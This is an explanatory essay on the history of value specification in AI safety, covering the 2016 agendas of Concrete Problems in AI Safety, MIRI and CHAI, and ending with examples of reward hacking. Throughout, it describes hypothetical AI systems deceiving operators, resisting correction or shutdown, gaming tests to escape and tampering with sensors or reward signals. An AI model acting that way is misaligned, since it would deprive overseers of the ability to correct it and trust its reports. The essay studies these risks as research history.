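# How the 2016 AI safety agendas turned value specification into a machine-learning problem

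## Value specification before 2016

Value specification is the problem of giving an AI system goals that match what its makers want, whether the makers write those goals out or have the system learn them. Through the 2000s and early 2010s, people working on it mostly had in mind a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human. In 2016, three groups set out research programmes that brought the problem closer to systems that engineers could already train. Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, added a second agenda to its 2014 one. The third group formed around Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

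Before 2016, researchers working on value specification had already given up on writing human values down in code. They thought a very capable machine would have to learn from data what to value, and they had a fairly detailed account of how that learning could go wrong. However, they had no trained system on which to test these ideas.

### The basic terms

The systems discussed here pursue goals in a narrow, mathematical sense. Engineers choose a quantity, called the objective function, and build or train the system to maximize or minimize it. If the function captures the makers' aims poorly or omits some of them, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the result as a standard case of misaligned values.

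In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "no cat". Training adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce an objective function, which measures the error between its answers and the labels. In reinforcement learning, people don't supply the right answers. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, and a reward function scores what it does or observes. Training favours behaviour that earns a high total score and produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. For a program that plays a video game, the reward function might be the score on the screen, and the policy maps each screen to a button.

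A utility function also assigns a score, but to states of the world as the system models them rather than to its sensor readings. Suppose an agent controls the heating in a room. If its reward depends on the thermometer reading 20 degrees, it can get full reward in a cold room by holding a match under the thermometer. If it instead has a utility function over the room's temperature in its model of the world, the match gains it nothing. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, preferred utility functions because builders care about changes in the environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. However, a utility function needs a model of the world in which "the temperature of the room" refers to something.

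### MIRI's 2014 agenda

MIRI's 2014 agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014; title from 2016), set out the programme that MIRI was following when the 2016 documents appeared. It first argues that because more resources help with nearly any goal, a system smarter than the best human minds would by default have reason to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators, and resist their attempts to change it.

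The agenda divides the research into three parts. The first, highly reliable agent design, is the problem of building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has. The second, error tolerance, is the problem of making the agent cooperate while its programmers correct it, since early mistakes are inevitable. The central notion here is corrigibility, the willingness of a system to be corrected or shut down. The third, value specification, is the problem of finding goals worth pursuing and getting them into the machine.

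Reliability took up most of the agenda. Four of its six research topics concern it: how an agent can model a world that it is part of, what makes a decision good, how to reason about logical consequences without the time to work them out, and how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein defend this emphasis with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned carefully and concluded that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described chess play in terms of trees of moves and backtracking, concepts that Poe had lacked. Without them, nobody could have justified confidence in a chess program's rules of thumb. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the theory of general intelligence to come before working systems too.

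They think it implausible at best that anyone could write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for a simple task, and they conclude that the agent must learn those intentions. They list four open problems in value specification.

- Multi-level world models. People state goals in terms of money or flourishing, while a machine may model the world in terms of something much finer. How can a system build, from raw sense data, a model with several levels of description, so that a goal stated at one level has something to refer to?
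- Ambiguity identification, or detecting cases that the training data leave undecided, so that the system can ask a person.
- Operator modelling. The system needs a model of the person it works for, from which it can extract that person's preferences. The method has to keep working as the model grows more accurate, up to the point where it represents the person as one physical part of a larger world.
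- Normative uncertainty, the question of what to do when one is unsure what one ought to do. Soares and Fallenstein class this one as philosophical.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour by assuming that the person is pursuing it, gave the agenda a starting point for operator modelling. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) describes a case that the existing methods would get wrong. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer, and report that the friend is safe. The second option is better as far as the operator can observe, since the report is the same and the operator's life is more pleasant, but most people who knew the facts would reject it. The system therefore has to learn preferences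 about the state of the world, which a record of observations is not enough to determine.

If the ratings that guide the system depend on its model of the operator, the system can also raise them easily by changing the operator into someone easier to please. Forbidding it to affect the operator would not solve this, because even a clarifying question affects the person who hears it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) examined a related problem, that an agent's present values influence how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. He reports a full solution for agents that hold a probability distribution over utility functions, but adds that no general agents with the required features are yet known.

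### The argument that values must be learned

MIRI released Soares's report in January 2015, the last of six that, according to MIRI's *New report*, describe and motivate its agenda. Soares's report gives the main argument for learning values.

Soares starts with a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer. Programmers who specify the goal with some care might ask for a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. This goal does not rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories, or kidnapping test subjects. The programmers presumably wanted a cure without any of these, but they did not include that condition in the goal.

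His second case is a real proposal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, suggested training a simple system to recognize positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent system to produce as many of those emotions as possible, as scored by the recognizer. Soares expects such a machine to manufacture enormous numbers of easily made animatronic figures that set off the recognizer. Hibbard acknowledged the flaw in 2012. The fault lies in what the score leaves out, and not in hand-coding alone, because the recognizer is itself a product of machine learning. Soares pictures three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience falls in a small region where the objects are about two metres tall and matter morally. Hibbard's score depends only on the number,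 which is highest when the objects are tiny and have little moral worth.

Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) gives the general form of the point. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the genie in the lamp and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, this was part of his argument that the danger in advanced AI comes from its ability to make high-quality decisions and doesn't require emergent consciousness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the same outcome "perverse instantiation", in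 which the machine satisfies the goal as stated in a way that defeats its purpose.

A small example shows why optimization changes variables that the objective omits. Suppose a team has 10 hours to divide between x hours of research and y hours of safety checks, and its objective counts only x. The best solution is x = 10 and y = 0. Safety checks go to zero because they take hours away from research, even though the objective doesn't penalize them. Soares cites a theorem of linear programming that a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region. He extends this to goals in general "for intuitively similar reasons", but this is an analogy that the theorem does not cover.

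Russell wrote "often", and how often is a fair question. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that the claim is not immediately obvious. It is likely true when maximizing the k variables drives them to values that would not occur naturally, but it might fail when the variables need only reach some plausible value. (The title does suggest that holding a quantity steady belongs among the dangerous cases too.)

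Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, later worked out exact conditions for one mathematical model. A person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only J of them. Increasing any attribute raises the person's utility but uses more of a limited resource, which forces trade-offs. Each attribute also has a minimum value. Their first theorem, which is close to Russell's remark, is that if the optimization settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the optimization would not have settled.

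Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result alone need not be bad for the person. Their second theorem gives the condition under which it is, which is that for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u form a closed and bounded set. If the condition holds, optimizing any such proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it fails, a robot can push some proxy as high as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

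Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. The designer values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four may not add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and quality of engagement. Suppose, for illustration, that none of the four can fall below zero and that the ranking starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The best possible state is 5 for each, a total of 20. The optimizer may pass through that state, but it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1. The designer would see things improve for a while and then get worse than at the start. Economists call the wider pattern the principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another but has incentives that only partly match the other's interests. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still draws on that literature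 to explain why measurable proxies mislead.

Programmers could try to repair the goal. If Hibbard's machine would build animatronics, they could require that the emotions come from real humans. The machine may then drug the humans, and if drugs are forbidden, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Soares argues that each repair closes one causal path and the system takes the nearest path still open, because it is still maximizing the same count. The programmers also cannot list the paths in advance. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using a genetic algorithm, a search that varies and selects candidate designs, to evolve an oscillating circuit. On a simulated board with only the features people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a self-contained oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the printed circuit tracks into a makeshift radio and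 amplified signals from nearby machines. This is the only physical experiment in Soares's argument, and it supports the claim that search finds solutions the designers did not imagine, but it is not evidence about how complicated human values are.

Soares concludes that specifying values correctly by hand is difficult if not impossible. He relies on a thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that human values are both complex and fragile. According to the thesis, they are complex because no simple principle generates the rest, and fragile because getting a single dimension wrong, such as respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all the value of an outcome. Soares says he assumes this thesis and does not defend it.

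Some readers of the report's announcement on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The Value Learning Problem*, were unconvinced. One proposed starting from life expectancy adjusted for disability or quality of life, which is easier to measure than happiness and tracks rather well which societies are good to be born into. Another answered with Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. Life expectancy is high in good places because good things tend to go together, and anyone who aimed at it directly would find many ways to make lives longer and worse. The first reader granted that even the best simple measure might not be good enough to hand to a very capable machine, but said it would still help people compare societies. That seems right, but Soares's argument concerns strong optimization, under which a measure good enough for comparison can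 still fail. A third reader complained that the report stated theorems and guesses in much the same tone, and Soares reworded the passage on linear programming in reply.

Programmers cannot write a rule for spotting cats in video, but they have trained systems to recognize them. A system might likewise learn a goal that nobody can write down, an approach Soares calls inductive value learning. The system builds a causal model of the world, predicts the outcomes of its available actions, rates those outcomes, and takes the action with the highest rating. Training on labelled data adjusts the ratings. The data would have to cover outcomes rather than images, and it is unclear what format such a data set would have.

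### Ontology identification

A system's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. Soares uses a simple goal, producing diamond, to show how a learned value can break when the ontology changes. The programmers, who think in terms of atoms, label training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. They also hard-code a tool that finds atoms in the system's initial world model. Later the system develops a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool no longer finds any carbon atoms. Every outcome then gets the same rating under the most probable hypothesis, so the system's behaviour comes to depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist. A chemist would recognise nuclei with six protons as the carbon atoms. Ontology identification is the problem of finding a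 method that lets the system do the same.

A reward function over sensor readings avoids the difficulty, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. But the system can then tamper with its sensors, as in the example of the match under the thermometer, and Soares expects a sufficiently intelligent system to behave well only until it can seize control of its reward channel. The MIRI writers therefore kept utility functions and worked on the translation problem.

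De Blanc, who introduced the problem, tried a solution on a toy case. An agent believes that it stands in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five. De Blanc looked for a translation φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, so that a new state s has utility U(φ(s)), where U is the old utility function. The translation may be uncertain, sending one new state to several old ones with different probabilities. He paired it with a translation in the other direction and chose the pair under which each model best reproduces the other's movements and sensor readings. He judged the match by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. A simple search from random starting values found several imperfect solutions. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the corridor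 matched up, and the middle position of the new model split about evenly between the two inner positions of the old one. The translated goal gave utility 1 to the right end and 0 to everything else, which agrees with common sense.

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and becomes intractable for large ones. He also wrote both corridor models by hand, so the test didn't involve an ontology learned by a machine. Four years later, Soares still thought the problem needed new ideas before anyone could formalize a solution.

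### Understanding intentions without pursuing them

Soares accepts that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to work out what its makers meant, but argues that this understanding would not make it adopt their aims. Similarly, people have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but they feel no duty to adopt that aim and have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent.

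In the design sketched above, the system's knowledge of human intentions belongs to its world model, while its choice of action depends on how it rates outcomes. Improving the world model improves the system's predictions, including those about what would upset the operators, but can leave the ratings unchanged, so the designers have to connect the two. Soares considers an architecture for this, "do what I mean", in which the designers mark off one part of the world model as the operator, set rules for extracting preferences from it, and let those preferences change the ratings. He calls this capability critical in the long run but hard to make immediate progress on. He also warns that a system that models its operators' disapproval may pass every test because passing is its only way out of the test environment.

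Several LessWrong readers disliked the contraception example. Some people condemn contraception because of what they believe sex is for, and after Darwin quite a few people tried to make evolution's supposed goals their own. These cases show that a creature can adopt the purposes behind its creation. But Soares's argument depends only on the weaker claim that understanding those purposes does not guarantee adopting them, which these cases do not refute.

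### Learned values without a system to learn them

By 2016 the idea of learning values was at least five years old, since it appears in the title of Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended ideal preference theories, which define the good as what people would want with better knowledge and reflection, so the content of the values again had to be discovered. But the learner itself remained theoretical. In an abstract included in MIRI's *New paper* (2016) that February, MIRI research associate Kaj Sotala still described value-learning AIs as "hypothetical" and objected that their designers had no satisfactory definition of human values.

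Soares and Fallenstein chose theoretical questions that did not depend on any particular design because, they wrote, most of the work of aligning smarter-than-human systems could hardly begin without working designs for them. Machines that learned something about people's preferences already existed, but the MIRI writers left them out partly because they judged them too different from the machine they were worried about to teach them much. When a reader asked whether the report covered the existing research on preference learning, Soares answered "not really." Apart from inverse reinforcement learning and a few other items, he knew of little that bore on a highly advanced system learning all of human values. Another reader replied that a minute's search had turned up work on learning utility functions from examples, and that the report should have assessed it.

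That judgement was shifting by the spring of 2016. MIRI's *May 2016 Newsletter* (2016) reported that "The Value Learning Problem" would go to a workshop on ethics at IJCAI, a large AI conference. It also announced a new machine-learning research programme, in which half of MIRI's team would look for ways to specify goals and guard against errors in advanced systems modelled on neural networks.

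## The 2016 documents and how they divided the problem

People from all three programmes spoke at an event in Berkeley shortly before the programmes got under way. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, ran it at MIRI's offices from 27 May to 17 June 2016. According to the schedule in MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, Russell opened with a talk on redirecting the whole field of AI. Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, who wrote Concrete Problems with five others, spoke on 2 June about training an aligned reinforcement-learning agent. Jessica Taylor of MIRI presented MIRI's machine-learning agenda the next day, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked with Russell, presented a design for agents that let people turn them off on 8 June.

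The documents also show these contacts. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) credits conversations with Christiano for inspiring some of its topics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) cited work by Russell's group two months before CHAI existed. The lists of problems overlap a good deal, but because the groups were talking to each other, the overlap is only weak evidence that they reached the same problems independently.

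### Concrete Problems

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, were the paper's lead authors and contributed equally. Their co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christiano, John Schulman of OpenAI, and Dan Mané, also of Google Brain. Google announced the paper on 22 June 2016 in a blog post for machine-learning researchers, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016). In it, Olah criticized most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and said that the concerns needed grounding in real machine-learning research. He called the problems minor today but important for future systems.

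Amodei explained why he wanted such a paper in a conversation that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He had seen speech recognizers do nearly as well as people on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers, then do terribly on accented or noisy speech. He found research on such failures scattered across largely unconnected parts of the literature, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He also found what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about machines smarter than humans thought-provoking, but he believed that machine-learning researchers should, for now, stick to the kinds of systems that people had already built. The paper was meant to sit between these two bodies of work, reviewing existing research and setting an agenda for what to do next.

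"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine-learning system when people specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or make other implementation errors. This definition excludes deliberate misuse, which they list with privacy, fairness and security as a related concern. They sort accidents by where in the process things go wrong, and illustrate each problem with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

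- **The objective is wrong.** Maximizing it does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. One problem here is avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Another is avoiding reward hacking: the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, so it disables its vision.
- **The objective costs too much to evaluate often.** The designer knows the right objective, or can at least ask a person, but only now and then, and the system extrapolates badly from the few answers it gets. The problem is scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask about every object.
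- **The learning process goes badly.** The objective is right, but the system learns from too little data, from badly chosen data, or with a model that cannot represent its situation. The problems are safe exploration (the robot may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet) and robustness to distributional shift (habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor).

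Only side effects and reward hacking concern a wrong objective. Safe exploration and distributional shift assume a correct one, and scalable oversight assumes that the designer can evaluate the correct one, though not easily. In MIRI's 2014 agenda, value specification was a research area of its own. Amodei and colleagues instead treat a wrong goal as one of several ways an engineering project can fail. They could review a sizable literature on exploration and distributional shift, but they had much less to review on side effects and reward hacking, and they describe their suggestions for those two problems as preliminary.

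Amodei and colleagues suggest that problems such as side effects and reward hacking may have received little study because systems were too weak to display them. An agent in a simple environment can cause few side effects, and it may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. They point to three trends that were changing this and gave engineers a reason to care now: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions affect what it encounters next; more complex agents and environments; and more autonomy, as when a system controls an industrial process instead of advising a person. None of these trends requires a superintelligent machine, and Amodei and colleagues argue that invoking one can make the discussion unnecessarily speculative.

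"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set correspondingly modest goals for the research. The paper proposes experiments on existing methods for each of its five problems. Where it discusses guarantees, for instance about systems in unfamiliar settings, it asks for statistical assurances about how often failures will happen. It contrasts this with MIRI's work, which it places "at a more philosophical level" and describes as not having focused much on modern machine learning.

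Amodei and colleagues say that parts of the paper were inspired by informal essays that two of them, Steinhardt and Christiano, published in 2015. The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, a reading list for CHAI, describes Steinhardt's essay as an overview of engineering challenges, potential risks and research goals. It also lists a series of Christiano's essays. In one of them, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), he argued that "narrow" value learning, roughly learning what a person wants in the task at hand instead of everything they ultimately value, was more tractable and that people had sometimes dismissed it too quickly. Much of the 2016 agendas' treatment of the older problem follows this suggestion.

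In 2015 Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published a broader predecessor, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in *AI Magazine*. According to the bibliography, it covers the economic effects of AI, its legal and ethical implications, and computer-science research on validation, verification, security and control. Amodei and colleagues cite it as an earlier call for work on safety that discusses accidents more briefly than their own paper does. Taylor and colleagues refer readers to it for a general overview of near-term and long-term questions.

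### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

MIRI released its second agenda in July 2016. Taylor wrote it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, all at MIRI. In the announcement, MIRI said it would split its research time about equally between the new agenda and the 2014 one. It also renamed the 2014 agenda from "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" to "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" so that readers could tell the two apart. Unlike the 2014 agenda, the new one was meant to help most if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and developed fairly directly from existing machine-learning techniques.

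Taylor set out the bet in a talk at the EA Global 2016 conference, reproduced in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She made three assumptions: that future AI systems will probably look like more powerful versions of current ones, that AI with general abilities will probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that building a "task-directed" version is a good idea. She was not confident that all three were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

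A task-directed system pursues a fairly concrete objective, such as curing cancer or building a million houses, and people help it clarify the goal and evaluate its plans. Taylor explicitly excludes the goal of learning human values and doing what people would consider good after enough reflection, because it is too abstract to count as a task. This narrows the older problem considerably, at least for the first such systems. Taylor hoped a task-directed system would be enough to prevent global catastrophes, so that people could then work on more ambitious systems with less time pressure. She also wanted it to need little more computing power than an unsafe competitor, since otherwise presumably few people would choose to build it.

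The agenda has eight topics. MIRI connects the first three with systems that act on their users' short-term preferences and give up some autonomy for safety. The other five are for systems that pursue goals on their own, where human oversight may not be feasible.

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: the ambiguity identification of the 2014 agenda, now posed for machine-learning classifiers.
2. Robust human imitation: imitating people who are doing complex and difficult tasks.
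3. Informed oversight: getting a system to act so that an overseer can judge its performance accurately.
4. Generalizable environmental goals: pursuing goals about the state of the environment and not about sensory data.
5. Conservative concepts: learning concepts that exclude very unusual examples.
6. Impact measures: penalizing side effects in the objective.
7. Mild optimization: stopping once the goal is pretty well achieved.
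8. Averting instrumental incentives: removing a system's default reasons to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

Taylor and colleagues say that these topics serve two approaches from the 2014 agenda, value specification and error tolerance. They include avoiding large side effects under error tolerance. They mention the agenda's third part, highly reliable agent design, only as a separate research programme.

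A system that has to tidy a kitchen illustrates the difference between the two approaches. Researchers working on value specification would try to give it a better notion of "tidy". Researchers working on error tolerance would accept that the notion will contain mistakes and try to keep the system from rebuilding the house or stopping a person who wants to correct it. But a good specification of people's values would also include "don't do anything drastic", and Taylor and colleagues concede that this blurs the line. They describe some of their eight topics as a mix of the two approaches and do not sort the topics into two lists.

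Their standard of success was far more demanding than that of Concrete Problems. They had in mind guarantees such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They also required solutions to keep working for systems much more capable than any that existed, so they rejected any method that depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. For example, a weak learner plays a video game as its programmers intended because it hasn't found the glitches that give a high score. A better learner finds them and stops playing as intended, so passing a test at one level of ability is only weak evidence about behavior at the next.

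### CHAI's programme

UC Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Russell, on 29 August 2016, according to CHAI's news list. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-maker, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to support the launch. The co-investigators and collaborators were Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan.

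Russell already had smaller sums for his own and his students' research: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He thought a fully funded centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy wanted an academic centre partly so that machine-learning researchers would come to see safety as a normal part of their field.

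Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, reported that Russell was delighted at the chance to "launch a serious attack" on what Bostrom had called the essential task of our age. Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn* quotes Russell as saying that having robot designers specify the values "would probably be a disaster" and that robots would instead observe people and learn from them.

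CHAI does not seem to have issued a research agenda in 2016. Open Philanthropy's grant page lists four topics that the centre "may focus on": learning values from varied sources, such as text and video; value functions that depend on partly observable and partly defined terms, such as "health" and "death"; the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and computationally limited; and conceptual questions, such as trade-offs among people. The *Annotated Bibliography* comes a little closer to an agenda, since it divides the field into problem areas such as corrigibility, preference inference, reward engineering, robustness and transparency. It probably dates from late 2016, because MIRI's *December 2016 Newsletter* (2016) reports that MIRI and other safety researchers had helped to compile a reading list for the centre. Because it is a reading list and not a plan of work,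 readers have to reconstruct CHAI's plans from papers and talks.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, is the earliest of these papers and predates the centre. It describes a game between a person who knows the reward function and a robot that tries to maximize it without knowing it. Conn dated the paper's publication to August, but Russell had already discussed the work in his talk on 27 May, and the Future of Humanity Institute reported that it drew a lot of interest at the colloquium.

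The slides of that talk, Russell's *AI: The Story So Far* (2016), are the clearest statement of the programme from before the launch. Russell points out that AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory all assume that someone supplies the utility from outside. He proposes to drop this assumption and offers "three simple ideas": the robot's only objective is to maximize the realization of human values, it is initially uncertain about those values, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. Russell (2017) repeats the three ideas in slides from January 2017, after the centre had opened, and gives CHAI's aim as turning AI research in general towards "provably beneficial systems".

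Russell kept the ambitious target of making human values themselves the objective, whereas Taylor, in MIRI's new agenda, wanted a system that could do a task without first learning those values. But Russell proposed learning them from human behaviour, of which there are vast records, instead of from the data set of labelled outcomes that Soares had imagined. He also argued that companies had economic reasons to work on value learning, because robots in human environments would need to learn values long before they were superintelligent.

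In the 2016 slides, Russell put an asterisk after both "provably" and "beneficial". The theorems he had in mind for inverse reinforcement learning were about "probably approximately aligned learning", a play on a standard type of result in learning theory, that a learner's error will be small with high probability. This is weaker than a guarantee of no significant mistakes. It also applies to a mathematical model of the person, and Russell listed among the difficulties that humans are irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed and different from one another. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) specified that the human in the game "usually" acts according to the value function.

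### Matching the lists

When MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda, it included a chart matching its topics with those of the 2014 agenda and Concrete Problems. The table below follows that chart, with three additions. The CHAI column is this report's interpretation of the talks and papers just described. The corrigibility entry comes from the text of Taylor and colleagues, who call it a subproblem of averting instrumental incentives. The last row covers a topic that is not in the chart.

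| MIRI's heading | 2014 agenda | Machine-learning agenda | Concrete Problems | CHAI's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability | Realistic world-models (naturalized induction, ontology identification) | Generalizable environmental goals | Avoiding reward hacking | Value functions over partly observable terms |
| High reliability | Decision theory; logical uncertainty; Vingean reflection | – | – | – |
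| Error tolerance | Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification | Robustness to distributional shift | Robot's incentive to ask questions |
| Error tolerance | – | Robust human imitation | – | Inverse reinforcement learning (loosely) |
| Error tolerance | – | Informed oversight | Scalable oversight | – |
| Error tolerance | – | Conservative concepts | – | – |
| Error tolerance | Domesticity | Impact measures | Avoiding negative side effects | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
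| Error tolerance | – | Mild optimization | – | – |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | Averting instrumental incentives | – | The off-switch problem |
| Error tolerance | – | – | Safe exploration | Robot's incentive to explore cautiously |
| Not in the chart | Operator modelling | – | – | Learning values from human behaviour |

Among the 2014 terms, naturalized induction concerns modelling a world that contains the agent, logical uncertainty concerns reasoning in limited time, and Vingean reflection concerns trusting a smarter successor. A "domestic" system has little effect on its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues themselves suggest the match between side effects and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, since, they argue, a system that understands what other people want can avoid harming their interests. They add that practical systems were still a long way from understanding people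 well enough.

In its chart, MIRI marked matches with an equals sign for two names of the same concept and a tilde for similarities, some of them "very rough". It used the equals sign only for ambiguity identification and impact measures, both times between its own two agendas. Every match with a topic from Concrete Problems got a tilde. In the agenda, Taylor and colleagues go further in one case and say that ambiguity identification and robustness to distributional shift pose the same underlying technical challenge. They also put part of scalable oversight under ambiguity identification, because a system with few evaluations has to notice when its data do not determine the correct reward function. In the chart, scalable oversight appears only beside informed oversight.

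The chart has no heading for value specification, even though the agenda it accompanied names this as one of its two approaches. Of the four open problems that Soares and Fallenstein had listed under value specification, ambiguity identification moved to error tolerance. The need for a world model that goals can refer to appears as ontology identification, under high reliability. Operator modelling and normative uncertainty are missing. This is a chart in a blog post, and MIRI may have had no new work to report on those two. But Russell's group, CHAI, was working on modelling the person whose values count, so its main line of research has no natural place in the chart.

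MIRI also placed reward hacking under high reliability, beside realistic world-models, because it considered realistic world-models and environmental goals to be strategies for avoiding reward hacking. That reason fits sensor tampering, as with the match under the thermometer, but it fits less well when the objective has an easy loophole. Amodei and colleagues count that case as reward hacking too, and trace it to a wrong objective function. In the same announcement, MIRI itself introduces environmental goals as a problem of specifying goals robustly. By that description, reward hacking and environmental goals would both belong under value specification.

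CHAI's *Annotated Bibliography* drew the boundaries in yet another way. It filed Concrete Problems and MIRI's machine-learning agenda under robustness, a category that included robustness to misspecified goals, and gave both the highest priority rating. It put *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* under preference inference. It warned that its categories overlap. Still, both MIRI and the bibliography treated the two agendas mainly as research on coping with mistakes, and learning what people want had become the speciality of Russell's group.

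### After 2016

The researchers soon moved between institutions. Amodei had left Google for OpenAI by the end of August 2016, according to Conn's introduction to their conversation. By December, according to MIRI's newsletter, two researchers from the same circles had joined the safety team at Google DeepMind: Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Jan Leike of the Future of Humanity Institute, who had spoken at the colloquium. Critch, who co-wrote MIRI's machine-learning agenda, was at CHAI by June 2020, when Critch and Krueger (2020) asked how technical research could take account of risks to humanity's survival in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*.

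Taylor kept working on ambiguity identification at MIRI for a time, and the published version of her talk links to her later results with Ryan Carey on learners that have to avoid catastrophic errors. CHAI outlasted its launch grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a five-year renewal in January 2021 to expand research and student training. The renewal was for $11,955,246, more than twice the original five-year grant. In 2026 the centre was still asking for donations on its website.

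## Reward hacking: objectives met in the wrong way

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that satisfies the formal objective but defeats its purpose. Hibbard's machine, which Soares expected to manufacture smiling animatronic figures, would do this on an enormous scale. Amodei and colleagues start with a smaller example. Suppose the program that computes an agent's reward has a buffer overflow, a bug that lets data spill into the wrong part of the computer's memory, and the agent finds that it can use the bug to get an extremely high reward. Although the designer sees this as an error, for the agent it is part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other way of getting reward.

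### Proxies, sensors and reward signals

The term covers three cases, which call for different repairs.

- A proxy comes apart from the goal. A designer notices that a robot's success at cleaning an office usually rises with the amount of bleach it uses, and rewards it for using bleach. The robot pours bleach down the drain.
- The agent fools a sensor. In a test environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent earns reward for the number of tomato plants that look watered. If it puts a bucket over its head, it can't see any dry plants, and they all look watered.
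- The agent tampers with the reward signal. A program that plays a board game could alter the sensor that counts its score.

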